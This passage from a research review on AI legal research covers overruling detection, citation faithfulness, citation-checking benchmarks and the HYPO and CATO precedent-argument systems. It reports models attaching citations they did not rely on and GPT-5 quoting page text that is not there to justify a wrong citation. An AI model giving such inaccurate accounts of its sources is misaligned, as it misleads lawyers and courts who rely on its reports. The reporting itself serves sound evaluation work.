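The interpretation of a constitution or statute can also change while its text stays the same. The text of Brazil's presumption of innocence has not changed since 1988, but de Martim traces three reversals, in 2009, 2016 and 2019, on whether a person can go to prison before their final appeal. A search that returns the correct, current text would miss all three.

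Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can identify an overruling when given the opinion that announces it. An earlier task in *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tests, used only short excerpts. Zhang and colleagues used 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases and supplied full US Supreme Court opinions, with a median length of about 17,600 words. The models had to name every case the opinion overruled, confirm a true statement that one case overruled another, and reject the same statement with the two cases reversed.

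| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the true statement | Rejected the reversed statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |

The perfect scores in the last column are weak evidence of understanding. A model only needs to compare two dates to reject the reversed statement, and one that always answered "false" would also score 100%. Many of the failures in the middle column were "unknown" answers, including 131 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied the overruling in 55 cases. In the naming task, GPT-5 scored 82% on opinions since 1954 but 35% on those before 1882, though the older group had only 17 pairs.

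The scoring was strict, since a model that named only one of two overruled cases got no credit, and newer models may well do better. But the test was easier than real research in one respect, because the models received the overruling opinion, whereas a researcher usually starts with the old case and has to discover the later one.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

A cited source may support a claim even though the model never relied on it. For example, a model that learned the 60-day appeal limit in training could write the limit from memory, then find Rule 4(a)(1)(B) among the retrieved passages and cite it because it matches. This citation would pass a support check, which tests whether a source backs the claim attached to it. Causal faithfulness also requires the source to have influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues call citations attached to an answer from memory "post-rationalized".

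They looked for this behaviour in Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model first answered a set of general-knowledge questions. They then took short phrases that it had supported with citations, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted each onto a document it had not cited for that phrase, and asked the questions again. A bare phrase adds no real evidence, so they treated a citation to the altered document as a sign that the model was just matching words.

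The model repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of the new answers. Among these, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that were post-rationalized, although the paper's abstract describes it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. A relevant document may also be reasonable to cite once it contains the phrase. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeats the test with an added control and extends it to models trained to search, whose developers had reported only answer quality.

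*Cited but Unused* (2026) replaces a value throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asks the question again. In the appeal example, a tester could change "60 days" to "45 days". An answer of 45 would show that the model used the passage, while an answer of 60 would count as coming from memory. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) uses similar edits to study whether training affects a model's accuracy differently from its response to altered evidence.

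A second approach removes evidence and checks whether the answer changes. In an example from *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), the researchers delete the passage stating where a museum's founder was born. A model that relies on its sources should then stop naming the city, and the model they trained did. They present this as an illustration, since one case cannot show how often it happens. Removing any material could make answers worse, so *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) compares deleting the cited items with deleting the same number of uncited ones.

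These tests have limits. A model might recognise that "45 days" is wrong and answer 60, even though it would have relied on an accurate passage. Swapping a number is also much easier than altering the scope of a holding without changing the rest of the opinion.

Causal faithfulness also matters less for a claim that someone has already checked. A judge needs to know whether Rule 4(a)(1)(B) supports the 60-day deadline, not how the model produced the sentence. Causal faithfulness matters more for predicting errors nobody has checked for, particularly after the law changes. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* describes an exam answer in which OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, a rule on when courts defer to government agencies. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. Adding the new decision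 to a database would correct such an answer only if the retrieved text overrode what the model had learned in training.

### What repeated searching can fix

Many of these faults come from searching once and reading fragments. A research agent is a model that chooses its own searches and what to read next. It can open the full opinion, follow a cross-reference to an exception, or check a case's later history if it has access to a citator.

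Some evidence suggests that better searching helps. Zhao and colleagues tested a simple version in which the model drafts an answer, uses the draft to search again, and repeats this for three rounds. Their best system used this method and found 46% of the listed decisions in its first ten results, compared with 19% for keyword search. Most of that gain probably came from embeddings, since on average a single embedding search did only slightly worse than the repeated one. LLRX reports a randomised trial with 127 law students in which those using a retrieval-based legal tool made about as many hallucination errors as those working without AI, while those using a reasoning model without retrieval made more.

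Reading whole opinions avoids the splitting problem, but the overruling test shows that models with the full text could still misread it. An agent's choice of what to read can also skew its conclusion, even if every citation is accurate. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) studies this with questions from medical reviews, where the documents an agent reads may lean further in one direction than the documents available to it. The researchers' correction made their estimate of the overall evidence 39% less sensitive to how the search ranked documents on the review questions, and up to 87% less sensitive for a public research agent. But the correction uses only the documents the search found, so it cannot account for any the search missed.

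Contrary sources may be especially easy to miss. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had GPT-5.1 fill in citations in scientific papers. In the sample, a third of the human authors' citations contrasted with the cited work, compared with about 11% of the model's citations when it worked from memory and about 10% when it could search the web. If legal agents behave similarly, they could produce well-supported briefs that omit contrary decisions.

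### Errors that remain when the right text is in the prompt

Researchers can separate search errors from reasoning errors by giving the model the correct source. Zheng and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini. Its accuracy on the bar exam questions rose from 50% without a passage to 63% with the correct one, and on the housing questions from 48% to 78%. More than a third of its bar exam answers were wrong even with the relevant law in the prompt. A perfect search would not have prevented these mistakes, though stronger models should make fewer of them.

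*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) found a similar pattern in essays by three models. Adding the relevant statutes to prompts that already contained sample answers reduced the share of false references to laws and precedents in o3's essays from 31% to 23%. Across all three models, experts complained about missing or incorrect statutes in 17% of the essays they commented on, down from 34%. Complaints about weak application of the law to the facts fell only from 31% to 28%. The samples are small, at 32 and 36 essays, but the results suggest that supplying the law helps models cite the right provision more than it helps them apply it.

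The Canadian test points to the same problem in individual claims. When Zhao and colleagues restricted the models to the decisions behind the experts' answers, an automatic check still found no support for 20% to 25% of the claims. They examined 25 of these claims from the best-performing model and judged 58% to be real errors, including misapplied legal tests and confusion between "shall not" and "may not". The rest were reasonable background or concluding remarks. If that small sample is representative, about 12% of all the model's claims were wrong or unsupported in a way that mattered.

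These errors are possible because a retrieved passage only makes some continuations more likely. The model can still state a conclusion without showing which facts satisfy the rule's conditions. De Martim proposes that the steps that determine legal validity use explicit records of each provision's structure, versions and official history instead of similarity search. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments, and is deliberately limited to finding which rules apply and in what version. Such a system could reliably supply both parts of the federal appeal rule in their current wording, but the model could still answer "30 days" because it failed to treat the Department of Veterans Affairs as a federal agency.

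## Can software or people catch citations that do not support the claim?

Software now catches nearly all invented citations, but it misses many real citations that don't support the claim and wrongly flags many that do. In a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the model that found the most errors caught 84% of them, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. There is much less evidence on how well people do this work or how long it takes them.

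### How a support check works

A support check compares each claim in a finished answer with the source cited for it. Yuan and Wang (2025) describe a typical version in *L-MARS*. A language model first splits the answer into atomic claims, which are single statements a reader could check separately. The program then finds the source cited for each claim and ignores everything else the system retrieved, so a claim with a made-up web address can't pass even if another retrieved document supports it. Finally, a judge decides whether the source entails the claim, meaning the claim must be true if the source is.

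The judge can be a classifier trained on pairs of texts or a general language model that follows written instructions. Yuan and Wang used a language model, which could label a claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported, uncited, or citing a source the program could not reach.

Yuan and Wang ran this check on answers to 100 bar exam questions. When the system searched the web once, the cited source fully supported only 64 of 589 claims (11%). When a judge model could make the system search again, the figure rose to 147 of 621 (24%), while the share of correct exam answers changed little, from 71% to 76%. A low rate of bad citations can also just mean that a system cites less. A third version tried to replace citations whose source was unreachable, and dropped those it could not replace. Unreachable citations fell from 2.4% of claims to 0.9%, but claims without any citation rose from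 13% to 37%.

### Planted errors in real briefs

Measuring how well a checker works requires text whose errors are already known. Liu and colleagues, who also ran the experiment on eight generations of ChatGPT, built such a benchmark, LePhantomCite. Its 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty. A thousand excerpts come from 245 briefs filed in federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 are summaries of court holdings that language models wrote for the study by Dahl and colleagues. Liu and colleagues checked these summaries by hand against Westlaw and found that only 42 were correct.

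The benchmark includes five types of error. A citation may lead to no case, combine one case's name with another's volume and page, or give the wrong page of the right case. A quotation may have a word or two replaced by synonyms. The text may also misstate what the court held. For example, one altered passage says that parole commissioners acted under the Eighth Amendment, when the correct authority was the D.C. Revitalization Act.

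Liu and colleagues tested five language models on 390 of the excerpts, with and without search tools. Without tools, a model had only the excerpt and its memory. With tools, it could look up citations in CourtListener, search within opinions and search the web for up to 30 steps, while keeping a running list of what it had confirmed. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, running the Opus 4.8 model with access to CourtListener and the web.

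They report three scores. Recall is the share of errors that the checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. If a brief contains 10 errors and a checker raises 20 flags, 8 of them correct, its recall is 80% and its precision is 40%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 53% in this example. It stays close to the lower of the two.

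| Model | Precision, with tools | Recall, with tools | F1, with tools | Precision, no tools | Recall, no tools | F1, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 45.9% | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
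| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% | 25.3% | 43.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% | 14.6% | 35.1% | 20.7% |

Search tools raised recall for all five models but lowered precision for three. F1 fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B because the extra false alarms outweighed the extra errors found.

About 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained an error, where a passage could be a citation, a quotation or a statement of a holding. The paper's abstract gives only GPT-5's recall (0.844) and F1 (0.550), but these imply a precision of 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (2 × 0.844 − 0.550) = 0.408, which matches the table. We would expect this match if the researchers pooled the results over all excerpts before calculating the scores.

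For every 100 errors, GPT-5 finds about 84 and raises about 120 false alarms. A lawyer has to investigate more than 200 flags, and about 16 errors remain unflagged. Claude Code finds 63 of the 100 but raises only about 20 false alarms. It has a higher F1 score, but a lawyer who fears sanctions for a single missed error might still prefer GPT-5.

Recall also depended heavily on the type of error. The next table gives the results with tools.

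| Type of error | Number in benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 158 | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 58% |
| Mismatched case name | 189 | 100% | 84% | 97% | 100% | 84% | 49% |
| Wrong page | 177 | 53% | 4% | 51% | 19% | 26% | 19% |
| Altered quotation | 167 | 95% | 72% | 64% | 79% | 43% | 31% |
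| Misstated holding | 416 | 83% | 66% | 49% | 60% | 51% | 46% |

GPT-5 found every invented case and every mismatched name but missed about one in six misstated holdings, which are the errors most likely to mislead a court about the law. Newer models may do better, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and Liu and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over fully to real filings.

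The checking was also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, or roughly four per citation. At that rate a brief with 100 citations would take over 400 steps, and the longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000 citations. GPT-5 wasted steps by repeating an identical citation lookup in 40% of its runs. It reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of its runs, which accounted for 37% of the errors it missed. Another 31% came from failures such as stopping early or giving the answer in the wrong format. Better software and a higher step limit could probably prevent many of these misses.

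### What a checker cannot look up

The models did worst on wrong page numbers partly because they often had no access to the pages. US court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service holds them all. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, since the official numbering comes from commercial publishers' editions. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a precedent is still good law. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues cite commercial prices of up to $100 per query.

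Gaps in the free databases also cause false alarms. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. The better checkers searched other sources before deciding. For example, GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* under its Westlaw number, but it accepted the citation after a web search found a federal court document that cited the case under the same number.

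People who represent themselves in court are affected most, since they rarely have a subscription and often don't know that a chatbot can invent cases. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of court decisions since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Similar access in the United States would help people and software find the text of a decision, but they would still have to judge whether it supports the claim.

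### Why false alarms matter more when errors are rare

About one in four citations in LePhantomCite is faulty, probably a far higher share than in a careful lawyer's brief. False alarms are sound citations flagged as faulty, so when errors are rarer, a checker raises fewer correct flags but about as many false alarms.

*Is this Citation on Point?* tested how well fourteen model configurations could judge whether a citation supports a passage. The test used real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, with either the whole case or only the page number replaced. The models received the cited text, so they did not need database access. They caught 93% to 100% of citations swapped for an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

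On the briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 82.7% of the citations that gave the wrong page and wrongly flagged 11.9% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 54.0% and wrongly flagged 5.4%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 citations, assuming that every faulty citation gives the wrong page.

| Faulty citations per 1,000 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: correct flags | Gemini 3.1 Pro: false alarms | Gemini 3.1 Pro: precision | Claude Opus 4.6: correct flags | Claude Opus 4.6: false alarms | Claude Opus 4.6: precision |
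|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 207 | 89 | 70% | 135 | 41 | 77% |
| 50 | 41 | 113 | 27% | 27 | 51 | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 118 | 7% | 5 | 53 | 9% |

If 1% of citations are faulty, more than nine in ten flags from either model are false alarms. A lawyer who checks a dozen flagged citations in a row and finds them all sound may stop reading the flags carefully or stop using the tool.

Giving the models stricter instructions did not solve the problem. A revised prompt required them to confirm that quoted words appear on the page, and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right topic. This raised the share of wrong pages they caught in briefs by 7 to 36 percentage points, but it also raised the share of valid citations they flagged by 2 to 25 points. Ordinary text search can find most missing quotations if the program has the page, because finding them doesn't require a judgment about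 meaning.

### CitaLaw and the legal syllogism

A checker can compare the parts of a passage instead of asking for one verdict on the whole. *CitaLaw* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases such a check on the legal syllogism, in which a rule of law (the major premise) and the facts of a case (the minor premise) lead to a decision (the conclusion). The benchmark has 1,000 questions about Chinese law, half from members of the public and half from the national exam for lawyers.

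When an answer cites a precedent, one language model extracts the circumstances, the illegal acts and the legal decision from both the precedent and the citing sentence. A second model, trained on Chinese legal material, then scores how far each part of the precedent entails the matching part of the sentence. In one exam question, a thief used violence against a person who had come to the building to post flyers, and the answer says this was theft and intentional injury, but not robbery. A precedent with similar violence but a robbery conviction would match on the acts and fail on the decision, a difference that a single similarity score might not show.

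Human annotators agreed fairly well with the results of both steps. Cohen's kappa was 0.79 for extraction, on 50 questions from each half of the benchmark, and 0.69 for the entailment scores, on 50 exam questions. But the annotators who rated entailment used parts that the model had already extracted, so the 0.69 doesn't account for any extraction errors.

The scores for precedents also varied little between systems. On the exam questions, the score for circumstances stayed between 66 and 70 out of 100 for all 15 combinations of model and method. These included combinations in which the model wrote its answer without seeing any sources and the program attached citations afterwards. Either these systems cite equally well, or the check doesn't detect the differences between them.

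Taranukhin and Shwartz point out that a sentence-level check like this would at least partly pass the 30-day appeal answer, because the cited rule states a 30-day limit.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

A model drafting an argument may cite a case because it is on the right topic, and a model checking the argument may accept the citation for the same reason. *Is this Citation on Point?* gives the example of a passage on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a securities law rule that courts read statements in context. The passage cited page 371 of a case about Donald Trump's casinos, but the correct page was 364. Page 371 discusses competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the text explicitly stated the rule, quoting words that do not appear on the page.

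When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page, its explanation referred to supporting text that wasn't on the page about two-thirds of the time. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

Yuan and Wang tried to reduce the risk of shared mistakes by using models from different companies. An OpenAI model wrote the answers, a Google model judged them, and an Anthropic model rejudged a sample of 57 claims. The two judges agreed well, with a kappa of 0.68. But when a person labelled 65 claims without seeing the Google model's verdicts, the kappa between the person and the Google model was only 0.46, below the minimum of 0.55 that Yuan and Wang had set in advance.

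Much of the disagreement was about whether web pages could be opened. Of 20 addresses the Google model had reached, 15 failed when the person tried them later. Among the 35 claims where neither reported an unreachable source, the kappa was 0.52, still below the minimum. The samples are small, and the person worked partly from passages picked by another Anthropic model, so the person's check was not fully independent either. Still, two models can agree with each other more than they agree with a person, so their agreement is weak evidence that a citation is sound. Yuan and Wang ask readers to trust their comparisons between systems but not the individual labels.

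Drafting and checking are partly separate skills, which gives some reason for optimism. In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), which tests models without search tools, the legal model SaulLM-54B was very good at spotting citation errors but poor at recalling the right citation. *GauntletScore* (2026) compares several models checking together with each model checking alone, and reports that the combination matches the best published checkers on a general fact-checking benchmark. That benchmark does not test legal citations, though, and *LegalCiteBench* notes that model judges still need larger-scale validation by human experts.

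### How well do people check?

Courts still rely on people to check citations. *GauntletScore* describes a rule, proposed in September 2026 by the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, that would require a human to verify the authorities and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI. The duty to check may extend to the other side's filings. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court declined to order sanctions paid to the opposing lawyers, partly because those lawyers had not alerted the court to fabricated citations.

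But people also make mistakes and disagree. For *Is this Citation on Point?*, three legal analysts with litigation experience each labelled 23 citations from the court opinions and 23 from the briefs, without seeing the expected answers. On average they matched the expected label 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs, with individual scores ranging from 70% to 96%. The sample is too small to compare people with models, but the results suggest that lawyers would disagree about some of the models' "false alarms", since the test assumed that every original citation was valid.

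Liu and colleagues' checkers also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, years before ChatGPT. Most were harmless, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, but they show that human review misses errors too.

There is even less evidence on speed. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype built to help lawyers check AI summaries of depositions, the transcripts of witnesses' sworn testimony before trial. The paper's nine transcripts average about 3,760 lines, so comparing a summary with the whole transcript takes a lot of work. The prototype uses a language model to extract facts from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. It then marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in the summary, and the lawyer can click through to the testimony.

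In one example, a summary cites testimony for the claim that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The testimony mentions the $10 million but not life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as insufficient. The lawyer decides whether to change the text.

Farzi and colleagues demonstrate their prototype without a user study, so they did not measure whether it helped lawyers work faster or catch more errors. They cite a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text cut the time legal experts spent editing summaries and increased their trust in the summaries. More trust helps only if the summaries are accurate. The prototype's list of facts also comes from a language model, so a fact that the model overlooked would not appear among the omissions.

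A checking tool could make reviewers less careful. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which examines how AI security auditors rely on other software, summarises research on other kinds of automation. People tend to accept a tool's wrong advice and overlook problems it did not flag. False alarms can lead them to ignore the tool altogether. Explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the tool's output is easier than doing the task. Asking people to decide before they see the tool's recommendation also reduces overreliance.

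A legal checker should therefore show the exact passage next to the claim, and perhaps hide its verdict until the lawyer has read both. This would make it easier to notice that page 371 is about casinos. It would help less with a misstated holding, which the lawyer may have to read the whole opinion to catch.

Experience may also make people more careful. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 law students in India, those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked AI output more often. These answers are self-reported, and more careful students may notice more fabrications. Many lawyers who filed false citations have told courts they did not have time to check. None of these studies timed lawyers checking the citations in a brief, so we don't know how long a full check would take.

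### What a check on single sentences misses

Even a perfect support check compares each claim only with its own source, so it does not test whether the conclusion follows from those claims. Yuan and Wang's checker also skips this test, because the model is instructed to leave out conclusions when it splits an answer into claims.

Suppose an answer to the person who sued the Department of Veterans Affairs states that Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day limit for civil appeals, that the court entered judgment on May 1, and that June 10 is therefore too late to appeal. The rule supports the first claim and the court record supports the second. The conclusion is still wrong because it rests on a false assumption that no exception applies. The answer never states that assumption, so a support check has nothing to compare with a source.

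An argument from precedent can fail in the same way. A brief might correctly report that a court enforced a contract in an earlier case, correctly describe the new contract, and conclude that the court must enforce this one too. The conclusion depends on whether the two cases share the facts that mattered to the earlier decision, and neither citation shows whether they do.

A support check also cannot detect contrary authority that a brief leaves out. Farzi and colleagues' prototype can list omissions because a deposition is a single document with a limited number of facts. A brief draws on the whole of the law, so a checker would have to find the missing case and would face the same search problems that may have caused the omission. To test the reasoning too, the checker would need the argument in a form that states which facts the cited case and the current one share, which facts differ,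 and what the other side could cite in reply.

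## How did AI and Law researchers program argument from precedent?

In the late 1980s, a program called HYPO produced arguments in this form. Given the facts of a dispute, it cited a precedent for one side, listed the relevant facts the precedent shared with the dispute, and showed how the other side could answer. Kevin Ashley, a former Wall Street lawyer, built it for his doctorate under Edwina Rissland at the University of Massachusetts. *Modelling Legal Argument* (Ashley, 1988) describes how it works.

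HYPO covered only US trade secrets law. A company that sues over a stolen secret (the plaintiff) has to show that the information was valuable, that the company made reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and that the defendant obtained or used it wrongly, for instance by bribing an employee or breaking a promise of confidentiality. Defendants often reply that they developed the information themselves or could have got it legitimately.

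### Comparing cases by dimensions

Cases with very different facts can be alike in law. In one line of cases, courts treated a scaffold, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water as relevantly similar to a car because each had a hidden danger. HYPO therefore compares cases along dimensions. A dimension is a kind of fact that can strengthen or weaken the plaintiff's claim, together with the direction in which it does so.

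One of HYPO's 13 dimensions applies only if the plaintiff disclosed secrets to outsiders. The more outsiders who received them, the weaker the plaintiff's position. The dimension for security measures has eight positions, from minimal precautions to nondisclosure agreements with employees. Other dimensions are simpler. For example, a bribe to the plaintiff's employee helps the plaintiff, but the absence of a bribe doesn't help the defendant.

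For each dimension, Ashley could cite at least one case in which a court had said that the feature mattered and had decided the case because of it or in spite of it. This was his answer to legal theorists who complained that accounts of analogy never explain which similarities are important.

In HYPO, a precedent is "on point" to the extent that it shares dimensions with the new dispute. One precedent is more on point than another only if it shares all the dimensions the other shares and at least one more. In one of Ashley's examples, one precedent shared three dimensions with the dispute and another shared two, but HYPO did not rank them because the two were not among the three. Ranking them by the number of shared dimensions would have assumed that every dimension matters equally. The program arranges the cases in a diagram called a claim lattice, with the dispute at the top and the most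 on-point precedents just below it. Precedents that it cannot rank against each other sit on separate branches, and each branch offers a different way to argue the case.

### The three-ply argument

HYPO presents its arguments in three steps, or plies. One side cites a precedent. The other side distinguishes the precedent by pointing out differences that justify a different result. It also cites a counterexample, a similar case that went the other way. The first side then rebuts. The exchange could continue, but Ashley notes that lawyers rarely take it further.

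Ashley and Rissland (1987), in *Compare and Contrast*, show this with a real dispute, *Crown Industries v. Kawneer*. Crown had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and accused Kawneer of misappropriating its secrets. Crown itself had disclosed information about the pack to a few outsiders.

HYPO first cites *Midland-Ross* for Kawneer because the plaintiff in that case had also disclosed its secrets and lost. Its response for Crown is that the *Midland-Ross* plaintiff had told 100 outsiders, far more than Crown had, and that the plaintiff in *Data General* won after telling 6,000. Its rebuttal for Kawneer is that the recipients in *Data General*, unlike Crown's, had agreed to keep the secret.

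The program then suggests a hypothetical change to the facts, which is the feature it is named after. If Crown's recipients had also agreed to confidentiality, *Data General* would be more on point than *Midland-Ross*, and Crown would have the stronger argument. A lawyer would then know which fact to investigate.

The judge in the real case also relied on *Midland-Ross*. Ashley compared HYPO's arguments with the court opinions in four cases, including this one, and judged that the program did well. Although this comparison can show that HYPO's arguments resemble real ones, four cases are too few to estimate how often the program would miss something important.

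Prakken, who studies formal models of argument, describes HYPO and its successor CATO as primarily rhetorical, because they generate debates and do not compute a winner. HYPO does compare the two sides' arguments, treating a cited case as strong if the opponent has no counterexample that is more on point. In a fictional case about an oil company whose former employee had left with a computer program, HYPO reported that "both sides can make a strong argument" and named one real case supporting each side.

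### CATO's 26 factors

Ashley moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where he and his student Vincent Aleven built CATO in the 1990s to teach law students how to distinguish cases. They replaced dimensions with factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side. HYPO determined which dimensions applied from a structured description of the facts, whereas in CATO a person reads the decision and records its factors, so the program never receives the underlying facts.

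CATO used 148 cases and 26 factors, 13 for each side. The factor numbers go up to F27 because there is no F9. The table follows the list in Zhang and Ashley's *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), with the meanings shortened.

| Favours the plaintiff | Favours the defendant |
|---|---|
| F2 bribe-employee: defendant paid plaintiff's employee to switch sides | F1 disclosure-in-negotiations: plaintiff told defendant during negotiations |
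| F4 agreed-not-to-disclose: defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | F3 employee-sole-developer: defendant's employee alone had developed plaintiff's product |
| F6 security-measures: plaintiff took concrete precautions | F5 agreement-not-specific: agreement did not say what was confidential |
| F7 brought-tools: former employee brought development materials | F10 secrets-disclosed-outsiders: plaintiff told outsiders |
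| F8 competitive-advantage: access saved defendant time or money | F11 vertical-knowledge: information is about customers and suppliers |
| F12 outsider-disclosures-restricted: outsiders had to keep the secret | F16 info-reverse-engineerable: others could learn it by taking the product apart |
| F13 non-competition-agreement: parties had one | F17 info-independently-generated: defendant developed its product itself |
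| F14 restricted-materials-used: defendant used confidential materials | F19 no-security-measures: plaintiff took no precautions |
| F15 unique-product: only plaintiff made the product | F20 info-known-to-competitors: competitors already knew |
| F18 identical-products: the two products were the same | F23 waiver-of-confidentiality: plaintiff gave up confidentiality by agreement |
| F21 knew-info-confidential: defendant knew it was confidential | F24 info-obtainable-elsewhere: public sources had it |
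| F22 invasive-techniques: defendant used invasive means to get it | F25 info-reverse-engineered: defendant did take the product apart |
| F26 deception: defendant obtained it by deceit | F27 disclosure-in-public-forum: plaintiff revealed it publicly |

Students have to learn that only some differences between cases are useful. When the plaintiff cites a precedent, the defendant can distinguish it by pointing to a factor that favors the plaintiff and is present only in the precedent, or one that favors the defendant and is present only in the new dispute. Pointing out the opposite differences would help the plaintiff, because they make the new dispute stronger for the plaintiff than the precedent was.

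CATO also helps students judge how much a difference between a precedent and a new dispute matters. Aleven grouped the factors under more general ones, called abstract factors, and linked these to five legal issues. For example, F4 supports the abstract factor that the parties had an express confidentiality agreement, while F23 counts against it. If the new dispute lacks a factor that helped the plaintiff in the precedent, the plaintiff can play down the difference by pointing to another factor in the new dispute that supports the same abstract factor. Without one, the defendant can stress the difference, because the precedent had a kind of support that the new dispute lacks.

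CATO has eight argument moves. A side can draw an analogy to a favourable case, distinguish an unfavourable one, play down a distinction or stress it. It can also cite a favourable case to emphasise its own strengths or to show that its weaknesses need not be fatal. Finally, it can cite a counterexample that is either more on point than the opponent's case or equally on point.

### One dispute, two precedents

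A small invented case file shows how the factors and plies fit together. It contains two precedents and a new dispute.

| | Case A | Case B | New dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| F4 agreed-not-to-disclose (plaintiff) | yes | – | yes |
| F6 security-measures (plaintiff) | – | yes | yes |
| F21 knew-info-confidential (plaintiff) | yes | – | – |
| F1 disclosure-in-negotiations (defendant) | – | yes | yes |
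| F16 info-reverse-engineerable (defendant) | yes | yes | yes |
| Winner | plaintiff | defendant | undecided |

The next table writes out the argument. The right-hand column shows which entries a reader would check.

| Ply | Statement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plaintiff cites Case A | "As in Case A, the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement." | F4 in Case A and the new dispute |
| | "The plaintiff won Case A, even though others could have reverse-engineered the information, as they could here." | Winner of Case A; F16 in both |
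| 2. Defendant distinguishes Case A | "In Case A the defendant knew that the information was confidential. The record here does not include that factor." | F21 in Case A only |
| | "Here the plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations. Case A records no such disclosure." | F1 in the new dispute, not in Case A |
| Defendant cites Case B | "The defendant won Case B, which also involved disclosure in negotiations and information open to reverse engineering." | Winner of Case B; F1 and F16 in both |
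| | "The plaintiff lost Case B despite taking security measures, as it did here." | F6 in both |
| 3. Plaintiff distinguishes Case B | "Case B records no nondisclosure agreement. The defendant here signed one." | F4 in the new dispute, not in Case B |
| Plaintiff answers on reverse engineering | "Case A shows that a plaintiff can win even if reverse engineering was possible." | F16 and winner of Case A |

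The defendant cannot use the security measures to distinguish Case A, because they are present in the new dispute but not in Case A and so make the plaintiff's position stronger. The plaintiff, however, has no precedent to show that a plaintiff can win despite F1, because the file has no case in which a plaintiff won after disclosing its secret in negotiations.

Case B shares three factors with the new dispute and Case A shares two, but Case B is not more on point because it lacks F4, which Case A shares with the dispute. The two precedents therefore go on separate branches, and by HYPO's criteria each side has a case that the other cannot counter with a more on-point one.

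The plaintiff might also play down the missing F21. Both F4 and F21 suggest that the defendant received the information in confidence. If the hierarchy links them to the same abstract factor, the plaintiff can argue that the signed agreement is enough. But the same records show that the plaintiff in Case A had both factors, which weakens this reply.

### What the records guarantee

A program of this kind can cite only the cases in its files, so it cannot invent one, and it cannot give a case a factor that isn't in the record. It compares the dispute with every relevant case it holds, so it will not miss a contrary precedent in its files, an omission that checks on single citations cannot detect, but it will miss any contrary precedent outside them.

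Because the records are simple lists, software can check arguments from other sources against them. Zhang, Gray and colleagues use the same format in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* to test three-ply arguments written by language models.

But the program does not check whether the records are correct. If someone had wrongly recorded F4 for Case A, the plaintiff's argument would be false, but every check in the table would still pass. A reader would have to check the court's opinion to catch the mistake, which is much easier if the record lists the page that supports each factor.

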